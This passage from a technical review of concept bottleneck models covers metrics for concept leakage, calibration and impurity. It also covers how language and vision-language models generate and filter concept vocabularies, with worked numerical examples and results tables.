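Capping the number of concepts a head can use limits how much information can leak, but it doesn't test whether any concept matches its name. A head that can choose its five concepts from thousands of random ones will do better than one given five at random. If training adjusts the concept extractor to predict the answer, even one concept can carry a lot of information about that answer. Margeloiu and colleagues jointly trained knee models with a single concept each, and these came close to the performance of a model with all ten.

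Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) change the extractor in CBM-Suite, a set of methods from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. If the extractor multiplies the embedding z by a matrix W_c and the head multiplies the result by W_f, the whole model computes W_f W_c z, which equals Wz for a single matrix W. With enough concepts, W can be any matrix, whatever the concepts are. Their linear CBM exceeded 85% accuracy on photographs in 100 categories when its concepts were random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law.

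The proposed remedy is an extractor with two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The two matrices then no longer collapse into one. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

A model can still classify images far better than chance using meaningless concepts. The non-linear model reached 85.5% with relevant concepts, so a drop of 25 points leaves it near 60%, while guessing would give 1%. This is likely because the extractor learns to imitate a VLM's similarity scores, which are weighted sums of the numbers in the VLM's image embedding, so even the scores for meaningless strings contain information about the image. A linear extractor can also learn good concepts, for example by predicting stripes correctly, but the model's task accuracy doesn't measure whether it does.

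Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a vocabulary before training. They compute a VLM's similarity between an image and every concept, standardise the scores, keep the 100 highest and turn them into shares p_j that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j$$

A low entropy means a few concepts stand out, and the maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61. On photographs of places, relevant concepts had an entropy of 3.08 and Roman law concepts had 4.51. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the human-chosen bird attributes had 4.31 and Roman law concepts had 4.49. The values also depend on the VLM, so no single cut-off separates good vocabularies from bad ones. Because the check comes before training, it cannot show whether the CBM will learn the concepts correctly.

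### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

The direct way to test learned concepts is to compare them with true concept labels. Plain accuracy is misleading for rare concepts. If 5 images in 100 show a necktie, a model that always outputs "absent" is 95% accurate. The F1 score used earlier for the birds avoids this. With P (precision) for the share of "present" predictions that are right and R (recall) for the share of present concepts found, it is

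$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model that never finds a necktie has an F1 of 0. But F1 needs a cut-off between "present" and "absent", and CLIP's similarity scores have no natural one. For this reason, Debole and colleagues use the AUC, which depends only on how the activations rank the images:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\hat c^{+} > \hat c^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(\hat c^{+} = \hat c^{-})$$

Here ĉ⁺ is the activation for a random image that shows the concept and ĉ⁻ the activation for a random image that does not.

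F1 and AUC both detect inaccurate concepts, but neither reliably detects leakage. In the OR example from the previous section, the leaky activation for c₁ was 0.1 when both concepts were absent, 0.4 when only c₂ was present, and 0.9 whenever c₁ was present. Its F1 (with a cut-off at 0.5) and AUC are both 1, the same as for the clean activation.

On a version of Shapes3D, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that differed only in the weight λ on the concept errors, 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Both scored 1.000 on concept accuracy, F1, AUC and task accuracy. After the researchers replaced every activation with the true concept value, one model still matched the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

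*Calibration error* tests whether an activation can be read as a probability. Among images with activations near 0.9, about 90% should show the concept. The usual version sorts n predictions into bins by their activation and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\text{share present in bin } b - \text{mean activation in bin } b\,\big|$$

If a model assigns a concept a probability near 0.9 for a bin of images, but only 60% of them show the concept, the calibration gap for that bin is 0.3. This overconfidence matters when a system asks people to check only concepts with uncertain predictions, because it will skip this one. Logits and cosine similarities must be converted to probabilities before calibration can be measured.

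A well-calibrated concept can still be uninformative or leaky. An activation that always equals the concept's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about any particular image. In the OR example, the calibration error is higher for the leaky activation (0.175) than for the clean one (0.10), which hints at the leakage. But changing the three leaky values to 0, 0.01 and 1 reduces the error to 0.0025, and a head can still distinguish the three cases.

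### The LEAK score

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by giving a simple classifier concepts that should be of little use. They rank the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the answer from the first concept alone, two more from the first two concepts, and so on up to all k. In each pair, one classifier receives the true concept values and the other the learned activations. The gap between their F1 scores shows how much more the activations reveal:

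$$\text{gap}_\ell = F_1^{learned}(\ell) - F_1^{true}(\ell) \qquad\qquad \text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,\,0)$$

Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers with true concepts, so it is the largest average gap possible.

In a model with two concepts, for example, the true values might give an F1 of 0.5 with the weaker concept alone and 0.9 with both, while the learned activations give 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are then 0.3 and 0, and Z = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, where 0.7 is the mean F1 for the true values. LEAK is therefore 0.3 / (2 × 0.3) = 0.5, which means the learned concepts achieved half of the largest possible gain over the true ones.

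Ordinary CBMs trained on human labels scored 0.10 on CUB, 0.18 on Shapes3D and 0.41 on CelebA. On CelebA, "big lips" and "bald" seemed to contribute most, and the gap stayed positive even with all 39 concepts included. The other concepts therefore cannot account for all the extra information, and the model must also have encoded something outside the concept vocabulary.

A score of 0 is harder to interpret. The score ignores negative gaps, so concepts that are mostly wrong can score 0 because they don't help predict anything. The linear classifiers can also overlook information that only a non-linear one could use. Dividing by Z also makes scores hard to compare between datasets. If the true concepts had given F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.98, a single gap of 0.03 would have produced the same LEAK of 0.5.

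### Disentanglement and impurity

The disentanglement part of DCI, an older set of measures for learned representations, tests whether each activation relates to one true concept or to several. Debole and colleagues train a non-linear model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the learned activations. The forest yields a relevance R_ij, which measures how useful activation i was for predicting concept j. Dividing by the total relevance of activation i gives shares P_ij that add up to 1, and the score for that activation is

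$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}$$

Suppose there are two concepts, and a "striped chest" activation has a relevance share of 0.9 for stripes and 0.1 for a warm-coloured chest. Then D = 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.53. D would be 0 if the shares were equal, and 1 if a single concept had a share of 1. The score for the whole model is a weighted average of D over the activations.

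The DCI formula doesn't depend on which concept has the large share. An activation named "striped chest" that tracks only the chest's colour would score a perfect 1, so DCI has to be used with a measure of accuracy. DCI can also penalise a model for real correlations. If bald men in the data often have beards, an imperfect "bald" activation will help predict beards, which lowers the score.

The *oracle impurity score* (OIS) allows for such correlations by using the true concepts as a baseline. In the version that Parisini and colleagues describe, a small neural network tries to predict each true concept j from each learned activation i, and π_ij(ĉ, c) is its AUC. Doing the same with true concepts as the inputs gives π_ij(c, c). The score combines all the differences:

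$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\pi_{ij}(\hat c, c) - \pi_{ij}(c, c)\big)^2}$$

In the OR example, the true value of c₁ predicts c₂ with an AUC of 0.5. The best predictor that uses the leaky activation has an AUC of 0.875. If the activation for c₂ is clean, this is the only difference, and the OIS is 0.375.

Debole and colleagues give a different formula under the same name. It compares relevance values from random forests instead of AUCs and takes no square root. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

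OIS does not measure extra information about the answer. It also takes a lot of computation, because every pair of concepts needs its own network, or more than 12,000 networks for CUB's 112 concepts. When Parisini and colleagues computed OIS repeatedly for the same model, the results varied so much that the score usually could not distinguish a leaky model from a cleaner one. Hard CBMs, which pass only zeros and ones to the head, scored about as high as models with substantial leakage. A related measure, the niche impurity score, measures information about a concept in groups of other activations. It was very high for hard models and tended to fall as leakage rose.

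### Measuring leaked information in bits

Parisini and colleagues base their own scores directly on mutual information. The *concepts-task leakage* (CTL) of a concept is the extra information that its activation carries about the answer y, as a share of the answer's entropy:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;\,y) - I(c_i;\,y)}{H(y)}\Big)$$

The *interconcept leakage* (ICL) of a pair is the extra information that two activations carry about each other:

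$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ J(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - J(c_i, c_j)\big) \qquad\text{with}\qquad J(a,b) = \frac{I(a;\,b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here J is the information that two quantities share, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies.

A model's CTL is the average over all concepts, and its ICL is the average over all pairs of concepts. In the OR example, the leaky activation carries 0.811 bits about y and the true concept carries 0.311, so the activation's CTL is (0.811 − 0.311) / 0.811 = 0.62. If the second activation is clean, its CTL is 0 and the model's CTL is 0.31. The two activations share 0.5 bits and have entropies of 1.5 bits and 1 bit, so the ICL is 0.5 / √(1.5 × 1) = 0.41. On real data, researchers have to estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points.

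One score measures leaked information about the answer, and the other measures leaked information about other concepts. Together they can show which concepts are risky to correct. Parisini and colleagues call one model leakier than another only if at least one of its scores is clearly higher and neither is clearly lower. They draw no conclusion when one score is higher and the other is lower.

Like LEAK, both scores rate a useless concept as clean, because they set negative differences to zero. They also measure activations only singly or in pairs, so CTL does not detect when the answer depends on a combination of several activations that are each uninformative alone.

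### Which scores predict the effect of corrections

Parisini and colleagues validated the scores against what happens when a user corrects every concept. Their intervention score is

$$S_{int} = A_{ref} - A_{corrected}$$

where A_corrected is the accuracy of the model's own head on true concept values, and A_ref is the accuracy of a head trained on true values from the start. A large difference means that the model's head had come to depend on something the true concepts do not contain. The reverse inference is weaker, since a model can respond well to corrections and still leak.

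The researchers trained soft and logit CBMs with different values of λ and computed how strongly each leakage score correlated with S_int. HAM10K contains photographs of skin lesions with 18 concepts, and the model has to classify each lesion as benign or malignant. All the datasets except HAM10K and CUB are synthetic, and the researchers could vary how closely related their concepts were.

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
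|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular data, strongly related | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites (simple 2D shapes), weakly related | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly related | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, weakly related | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, strongly related | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

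CTL did better than OIS on all eight datasets, and its correlation was statistically significant on each. ICL's correlation was significant on five and OIS's on three. ICL was slightly worse than OIS on three of the synthetic datasets, although the paper describes both new scores as consistently better. Even CTL is only a partial guide, since its correlation of 0.72 on CUB accounts for about half of the variation between models, and its correlation of 0.49 on HAM10K for about a quarter.

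CTL and ICL were also close to zero for hard CBMs, as Parisini and colleagues expected. This check is reasonable but not conclusive, because a hard model can still leak information through its mistakes. If it mispredicts "striped chest" mainly for certain species, the errors reveal the species.

### Benchmarks with a known rule

Errors in the concept labels, which are common in real datasets, make all of these scores less accurate. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by generating the data. In one benchmark, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types according to their body parts. Because the researchers generate the robots and set the rule that links parts to types, they know every concept value and whether the vocabulary is complete.

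They also measure *gain*, the accuracy of the CBM after corrections minus the accuracy of an ordinary network, to see whether corrections make a CBM worth using. On the robots, the ordinary network's accuracy was 88%. With the concepts that the rule actually uses, the CBM reached 92% once every concept was correct, a gain of 4 points. In a second version, the vocabulary listed only the six types of foot that occurred in the training images, while the test images had ten. The CBM then stayed about 2 points below the ordinary network even with every listed concept correct. It correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with new ones. A concept metric computed only on the listed concepts would not show this gap.

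Average accuracy can hide which concepts are wrong. One experiment compared two sources of corrections that were each right about 80% of the time. The first was a simulated expert, equally reliable on every concept. The second was a language model that could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Over the two vocabularies combined, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's achieved 11%.

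In the other benchmark, a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It may leave a board to a person, but must have 99% accuracy on the boards it decides. *WorkSaved* is the share of boards it decides minus the average share of concepts that people have to check. Making the images blurrier lowered concept accuracy only from 97.5% to 92.3%. But a valid board has to satisfy all 27 constraints, and the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. Without any human checks, the *WorkSaved* of a plain CBM fell from 80% to 59%.

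The robot results also show that low leakage, as measured by CTL and ICL, is reassuring only if the model computes its answer from its concepts. Among four designs trained with the incomplete vocabulary, an energy-based model (ECBM) had by far the lowest leakage, with a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a plain CBM. Before any correction, however, the ECBM predicts the robot's type from an encoding of the image, not from its concept activations. Those activations contained almost no extra information because the answer did not depend on them. These figures come from a single training run, but the explanation follows from the model's design.

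### Checks that need no concept labels

Most of the measures above require true concept labels, which most tasks lack. *Measuring What Matters* includes a leakage test that doesn't need them. The researchers "correct" a model with its own concept predictions, replacing each selected activation with "present" or "absent" depending on which side of the cut-off it is already on. This doesn't change which concepts are predicted to be present, so a model that uses only the presence or absence of its concepts should give the same answer as before.

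Removing the finer detail from the concept activations of three CBMs with automatically generated concepts lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 points. Supplying the true concept values instead lowered it by 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points, so most of the harm from correcting these models came from losing that detail. Some of the detail may reflect genuine uncertainty about the concept, so the test gives more of an upper limit on the harm from leakage than a direct measure of it.

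Schmalwasser and colleagues address a different problem, which arises when an extractor learns its concepts from one collection of images and then has to recognise them in another. They train a classifier to tell the two collections apart by their embeddings. If its error rate is ε, the estimated divergence between them is

$$\hat d \approx 2(1-2\varepsilon)$$

The divergence is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when the classifier is always right. On CUB and the annotated image collection Broden, the divergence had a correlation above 0.85 with the actual loss of concept accuracy. It can flag unfamiliar images but cannot detect wrong labels.

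For concept labels from a VLM, they examine whether the errors follow a pattern. If δ_k(x) is the error in the label for concept k on image x, and z_j(x) is one number in the image's embedding, the measure is the size of their correlation:

$$\rho_{kj} = |\text{corr}(\delta_k,\, z_j)|$$

Labeling errors that are uncorrelated with the embedding largely cancel out when a linear extractor learns from many images. If a VLM labels a boat in every image that contains water, the errors do not cancel, and the extractor learns to detect water. Estimating the correlation between the errors and the embedding requires true labels, but only for a sample of images.

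## Asking a language model which concepts to use

All the measures above take the concept vocabulary as given. People had already listed concepts for the knee x-rays and the birds, but most tasks have no such list. Many CBMs therefore use concepts generated by a large language model, which can describe almost any class for a few cents.

### From a class name to a list of phrases

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later CBMs reuse. For each class, the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to list the features that matter most for recognising the class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt included two worked examples to set the format. For "scuba diver", GPT-3's answers included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". Because the answers vary between runs,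 the researchers ran every prompt twice and pooled the results for all classes.

The prompt about surroundings tends to produce background concepts, such as "a road" for cars. These can raise accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they describe where a thing usually is rather than what it looks like. For the birds in CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the prompt about important features.

The recipe has changed little since then. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) sends the prompts about features and surroundings to the newer GPT-4, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also queries a language model class by class. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses similar filters for chest x-rays, with a longer length limit and a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

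### What the filters remove

The pooled list is noisy, so Oikarinen and colleagues pass it through five filters. Three use only text, and the other two use images. The text filters measure how similar two phrases are by combining cosine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a general sentence encoder.

The class "automobile" in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, shows what each filter does. The initial list had 177 concepts for all ten classes. The filters work on this combined list, so a few of the car-related phrases below may have come from "truck" or "airplane".

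| Filter | Removes a concept if | Car-related concepts removed | Concepts left (all classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | none | 174 |
| Class names | its similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "car", "cars", "vehicle" | 164 |
| Duplicates | its similarity to a concept already listed exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station", "a street", "a strong engine" | 154 |
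| Presence | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "a mechanic", "passengers", "several seats inside", "windows all around" | 147 |
| Learnability | the trained extractor's activations match CLIP's scores poorly (similarity below 0.45) | "a wheel" | 142 |

The final list still contains "four wheels", "a steering wheel", "an engine", "a road" and "a gas station", and the first two have the largest weights for "automobile" in the finished model. Without any filters, the three largest weights belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", so the model's explanation is circular. "A bed" also gets a small positive weight.

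The presence filter depends on CLIP's scores, which are an imperfect measure of whether a concept is present in an image. It deleted "legs" and "long legs" from a vocabulary for photographs that include horses and deer, but kept "an engine", which is usually hidden under the bonnet.

The filters have little effect on task accuracy. The CIFAR-10 model was 86.26% accurate with all five filters and 86.56% accurate with none. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, the filters cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380, and switching off the class-name filter changed accuracy by 0.04 points. Oikarinen and colleagues expected this because they designed the filters to make the model easier to read and to save computation. They chose the cut-offs by trial and error.

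Generating the ImageNet vocabulary again also barely changed accuracy (71.89%, against an average of 71.95%), but the explanations for individual photographs could look quite different. The explanation a user sees therefore depends partly on chance in GPT-3's output.

### Choosing concepts that are distinctive and varied

A list without duplicates can still be full of phrases that fit every class. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) starts from a much larger pool and selects from it. Its system, LaBo, asks GPT-3 to describe each class's general appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collects 500 sentences per class for about 20 cents. A smaller language model splits the sentences into short phrases, so that "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". A text search then replaces class names with a broader term, so that "leaves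 of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower".

From the candidates $S_y$ for class y, LaBo picks a subset $C_y$, by default of 50 concepts, that maximises

$$F(C_y) = \alpha\sum_{c\in C_y} D(c) + \beta\sum_{s\in S_y}\max_{c\in C_y}\cos(s,c) \qquad\text{with}\qquad D(c)=\sum_{y'} p(y'|c)\log p(y'|c)$$

D(c) measures how distinctive a concept is. For each class, LaBo averages the CLIP similarity between the concept and the class's training images, then divides by the total over all classes to get the share p(y'|c). D(c) is highest when a single class has nearly all the similarity. The other sum measures coverage. It adds up every candidate's similarity to the nearest chosen concept, whether or not the candidate was chosen, so it is large when the chosen concepts represent the whole pool.

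Suppose LaBo has to choose two of three candidates for "cardinal", with α = β = 1 and one other class to distinguish it from. "Red plumage" and "bright red feathers" each have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 across the two classes, so D = −0.50 for each, and their similarity is 0.9. "Black mask" has shares of 0.7 and 0.3, so D = −0.61, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.3. The two red phrases together score −1.00 for distinctiveness and 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 2.3 for coverage, or 1.30 in total. "Red plumage" and "black mask" score −1.11 for distinctiveness and 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9 for coverage, or 1.79 in total, so LaBo chooses them even though the mask is less distinctive. With hundreds of candidates there are too many subsets to try, so LaBo adds one concept at a time, choosing whichever raises F the most.

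Yang and colleagues compared ways of selecting concepts on 11 datasets. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Selection | One training image per class | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| Most similar to the class's images | 54.6 | 84.9 |
| Coverage only | 59.7 | 85.6 |
| Distinctiveness only | 61.0 | 85.3 |
| Both | 63.0 | 85.7 |

Picking the concepts that fit the class best was worse than picking at random, presumably because such concepts tend to repeat one another or fit similar classes too. With plenty of data, the choice hardly affected accuracy, and neither did the size of the language model. On ImageNet, the largest GPT-3 beat the smallest by 8 points with one image per class, and by 0.01 points with the full training set.

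### What still gets through

Yang and colleagues published the three concepts with the highest weights for a number of classes. Many are sensible, such as "black-and-white striped fur" for a badger. Others are not:

| Class | Concept | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Barbeton daisy | "named after the city of barberton" | not visible |
| Dermatofibroma (a harmless skin growth) | "generally not painful" | not visible |
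| Airplane | "amazing" | describes nothing in particular |
| Railway | a tramline that "runs along the length of the court" | describes a tennis court |
| Horse | "large bed in the back for carrying cargo" | false; describes a truck |
| Frog | "two short, sharp horns on its head" | false |

LaBo's tests cannot catch these errors. The search for class names only matches the whole name, so "barberton" alone passes. Distinctiveness is measured with CLIP's similarity scores, and a phrase that mentions Barberton may well score highest on Barberton daisies because CLIP has learned the name. LaBo does not check whether a phrase is true of the class or describes something a photo could show.

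To find out how common such concepts are, Yang and colleagues paid online workers to judge 100 highly weighted concepts from each dataset. On average, the workers marked 4.8% as non-visual, 8.0% as nonsensical and 10.2% as containing words they did not know. They also looked at ten photographs of the class and picked the ones the concept described, which came to 24% of the photographs. Blurry images and features that not every photograph shows account for some of the mismatches, but 24% is low for concepts that are supposed to explain the class.

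The selection step worsened another measure, how often workers agreed with CLIP. When workers looked at the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a concept, they agreed with CLIP on 14.1% of them, compared with 22.5% when LaBo chose its concepts at random. Yang and colleagues suggest that distinctive concepts are more specific and harder for CLIP to recognise.

A vocabulary can also lack necessary concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues found errors of this kind between similar species, such as the barn spider and the European garden spider, and noted that fine patterns may be hard to put into words. They suggest that combining automatic lists with a human expert may work best.

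### How large a vocabulary should be

A larger vocabulary is less likely to miss something, but it gives the prediction head more weights to learn. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2024), in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets*, work out this trade-off for a simple case. Each image is an embedding of d numbers that varies equally in all directions, the correct answer is a noise-free linear function of it, and the model learns from n examples. If $R_b$ is the expected squared error of a linear model on the embedding itself, the error with a set C of |C| concepts is

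$$R_C = \left(1-\frac{n\,(d-|C|)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)R_b + n\left(\frac1d+\frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon$$

ε measures the part of the true rule that no combination of the concepts can express. It is 0 for a complete set. The first term then shrinks as the vocabulary gets smaller, so the best vocabulary is the smallest complete one. The factor in front of ε grows with n, so missing concepts matter more as data accumulates.

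Suppose d = 512, a vocabulary of 50 concepts misses a fifth of the rule (ε = 0.2), and error is scaled so that always answering zero gives 1. With 100 examples, the plain linear model has an error of 0.80 and the concept model 0.73. With 400 examples, the plain model's error falls to 0.22, but the concept model's falls only to 0.26. The formula may understate the advantage of a small complete set, because in this noise-free setting a head fitted directly to 50 independent concept activations could recover, from 50 examples, a rule that depends only on them.

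As predicted, in experiments on CIFAR-10, vocabularies of fewer than 100 concepts did best with few training images, and vocabularies of more than 200 did best with many.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also analyse misleading backgrounds. If most dogs in the training data are outdoors and most cats indoors, a concept introduces more bias the more its direction in the embedding overlaps with "outdoors" or "indoors". On such photographs, CBMs were more robust than a linear model on CLIP's embedding to a change in the mix of backgrounds. However, the researchers had checked by hand that the vocabulary contained no concepts about the surroundings. An automatic list made with a prompt about surroundings would contain many.

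Their own procedure builds a vocabulary by adding one proposal from a language model at a time. It keeps a concept only if the concept's activation varies enough between images and adding it lowers the estimated error on held-out data. The second condition makes the choice depend partly on the task's data, and a poor result can trigger another proposal.

### Proposals from the model, decisions from the data

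*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) uses held-out data more formally. Its method, BC-LLM, keeps a short list of concepts, often about five, and revises them one at a time. Each concept is a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"

Before the loop begins, a language model summarises every image or document in a few key phrases and proposes a starting list. Each round then has four steps:

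1. Drop one concept from the list, and split the training data at random, for example into halves.
2. Use one half to find the key phrases that best predict the answer when combined with the remaining concepts. Show them to the language model, which proposes several replacements.
3. Have the language model answer each proposed question for every example.
4. Compare how well the old and new lists predict the answers in the other half, and keep or replace the concept accordingly.

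In its simplest form, with a single candidate, the probability of accepting the replacement is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{held-out answers}\mid\text{new list, other answers})}{p(\text{held-out answers}\mid\text{old list, other answers})}\right\}$$

The method always accepts a replacement concept that predicts the held-out answers better. It also accepts a replacement that makes those answers e² (about 7.4) times less likely about 14% of the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck on the first decent list of concepts.

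The split lets the data correct the language model. A model given no data proposes many irrelevant concepts, which makes the search slow and expensive. If it is given all the data, none is left for an independent test. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the procedure converges on the most predictive concepts as the data grows, even when the language model's estimates of which concepts are relevant are poor or inconsistent. However, a predictive concept can still be irrelevant. For example, a concept that tracks a misleading background would pass the test if the held-out data had the same background.

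They tested BC-LLM on CUB by separating the species within each of 37 bird families. To make the task harder, they did not tell the language model that the labels were bird species:

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% | 0.874 |
| Language model proposes once from key phrases | 64.0% | 0.810 |
| 370 concepts from Label-free CBM, answered by a language model | 55.5% | 0.759 |
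| CUB's human-made attributes | 65.8% | 0.835 |
| Ordinary network | 66.4% | 0.853 |

BC-LLM's lead in accuracy over the human attributes is uncertain, because the confidence intervals are wide (61% to 75% for BC-LLM) and most of them overlap. The effect on the concepts is clearer. As the training data for buntings increased, BC-LLM replaced vague concepts such as "sharp beaks", which fit every species in the family, with more distinctive ones.

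In a hospital study, BC-LLM added four concepts from clinical notes to an existing model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will be readmitted. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.64. Four clinicians rated the relevance of each concept on a scale from 1 to 3. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while those from the other methods averaged 2.1 or less. BC-LLM also keeps every list of concepts it passes through, so the share of lists that include a concept indicates how strongly the data supports it. "History of drug use" appeared in 76% of the lists and "multiple medications prescribed" in 12%.

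### A multiple-choice question for every concept and class

If the "horns" activation happens to be high for frogs, predictive data cannot show that frogs have no horns. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*, check for such errors by asking GPT-4o whether each concept is a critical feature of each class, an occasional one or unrelated to it. If the answer is "unrelated", the concept can no longer count in favour of that class.

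This requires a *conditional CBM*, in which a concept has a separate activation for each class, so the system can suppress "horns" for frogs without changing it for goats. CLIP computes each activation by comparing the image with a text that contains the concept, the class name and some learned vectors. This makes the activation harder to interpret, because "red crest" could score highly in the text about cardinals when the bird looks like a cardinal, even if its crest is out of view. Label-free CBM filters class names out of its vocabulary to avoid similarly circular explanations.

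The loop starts with a prompt for features that distinguish each class from similar ones. After the fact check, the system trains a conditional CBM on a few representative images and checks which concepts are active for each class. It deletes any concept that is active for no class, and any concept whose activations nearly match those of another concept that contributes more. It then prompts GPT-4o for features to distinguish classes that have no active concepts or share exactly the same ones. The loop ends when every class has its own combination of active concepts. On CIFAR-10, this took four rounds and left nine concepts. During those rounds, the system had trouble separating cats from dogs and birds from airplanes.

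With about one concept per class, the method was on average 6.15 points more accurate than LaBo with the same number of concepts. To isolate the effect of the loop, Jiang and colleagues compared the final vocabulary with the initial one. They also had another language model, GPT-4-turbo, judge whether each class's concepts were true and whether they sufficed to identify the class. The table gives accuracy and this interpretability score, both in per cent:

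| Dataset | Accuracy, initial → final vocabulary | Interpretability, initial → final |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7 → 74.6 | 67.9 → 79.3 |
| Flowers | 87.5 → 89.5 | 70.6 → 82.4 |
| Food | 85.3 → 85.2 | 70.9 → 80.0 |

The fact check had a larger effect on interpretability. Removing it lowered the interpretability score on CIFAR-100 from 79.3% to 39.6% but raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.0%, evidently because false pairings of concepts and classes helped the model classify images. The size of the drop should be treated with some caution. GPT-4o did the checking and a closely related model did the judging, so the score partly measures whether the two agree, and no people took part in the evaluation. The number of questions also grows quickly, to some 40,000 for 200 bird species and about as many concepts.

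### Training the model that proposes concepts

BC-LLM and the conditional CBM give a language model better information but leave the model itself unchanged. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train the generator, and they do so without class names or labels. The generator is a VLM, Qwen3-VL, that looks at each image and writes 16 different lists of visual attributes. CLIP then scores each list c by how well it picks out its own image x from a batch:

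$$R(c,x)=\log\frac{\exp(t_c\cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x'}\exp(t_c\cdot v_{x'}/\tau)}$$

The vectors t and v are CLIP's embeddings of the text and the images, scaled to length 1, and τ is set to 0.07. Suppose a batch has three images. If a specific description such as "olive-green body" has a similarity of 0.30 to its own image and 0.25 and 0.20 to the others, then R = −0.55. If a generic description such as "small bird, natural lighting" has a similarity of 0.28 to all three, its score is lower, at R = −1.10.

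For each image, the researchers pair high-scoring descriptions with low-scoring ones and keep the 16 pairs with the largest gaps. They then train the generator by *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better description in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. The updated generator writes new descriptions, and the cycle runs ten times. Training doesn't test concepts individually, but poor concepts become rarer because the descriptions that contain them score lower. At the end, the generator describes the training images once more, and these descriptions, with near-duplicates removed, supply the vocabulary.

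Xiang and colleagues trained the generator on 1,300 unlabelled photographs of plants and animals, then used it on eight datasets, including faces, CT scans and galaxies. Simple classifiers using its concepts beat the best of four earlier concept-based methods on every dataset, by 7.4 points on average. The margin ranged from 0.5 points on gravitational-wave images to 13.0 on galaxies. They beat classifiers using the untrained generator's concepts by an average of 14.6 points. Ten volunteers preferred the trained generator's descriptions to the untrained one's 96% of the time, but the comparison covered only 39 images, which were not chosen at random.

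Part of the gain in accuracy may come from the size of the vocabulary. Training also made the generator produce a larger number of distinct concepts, and a larger vocabulary can raise accuracy even if its concepts are meaningless. The reward also depends entirely on CLIP, so if CLIP associates a false phrase with an image, training will encourage the generator to produce that phrase.

However, starting from images does produce concepts that nobody would think to ask for. In a collection of skin photographs, many of the harmless growths had a coloured calibration patch beside them, and a classifier could learn to treat the patch as a sign that a growth was benign. The generator was given no information about the patches, but it produced concepts such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch". Xiang and colleagues used known examples to pick out the concepts that corresponded to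 the patches, used those concepts to find and remove 6,463 training images, and retrained the classifier. Pasting a patch onto a correctly classified malignant growth made the classifier miss it 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% of the time afterwards.

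## Asking a vision-language model which concepts an image shows

Even with a perfect vocabulary, each training image still needs labels for the concepts it shows. A VLM can supply these labels by scoring how well the image matches a concept's name, drawing a box around the concept, or answering a yes-or-no question about it.

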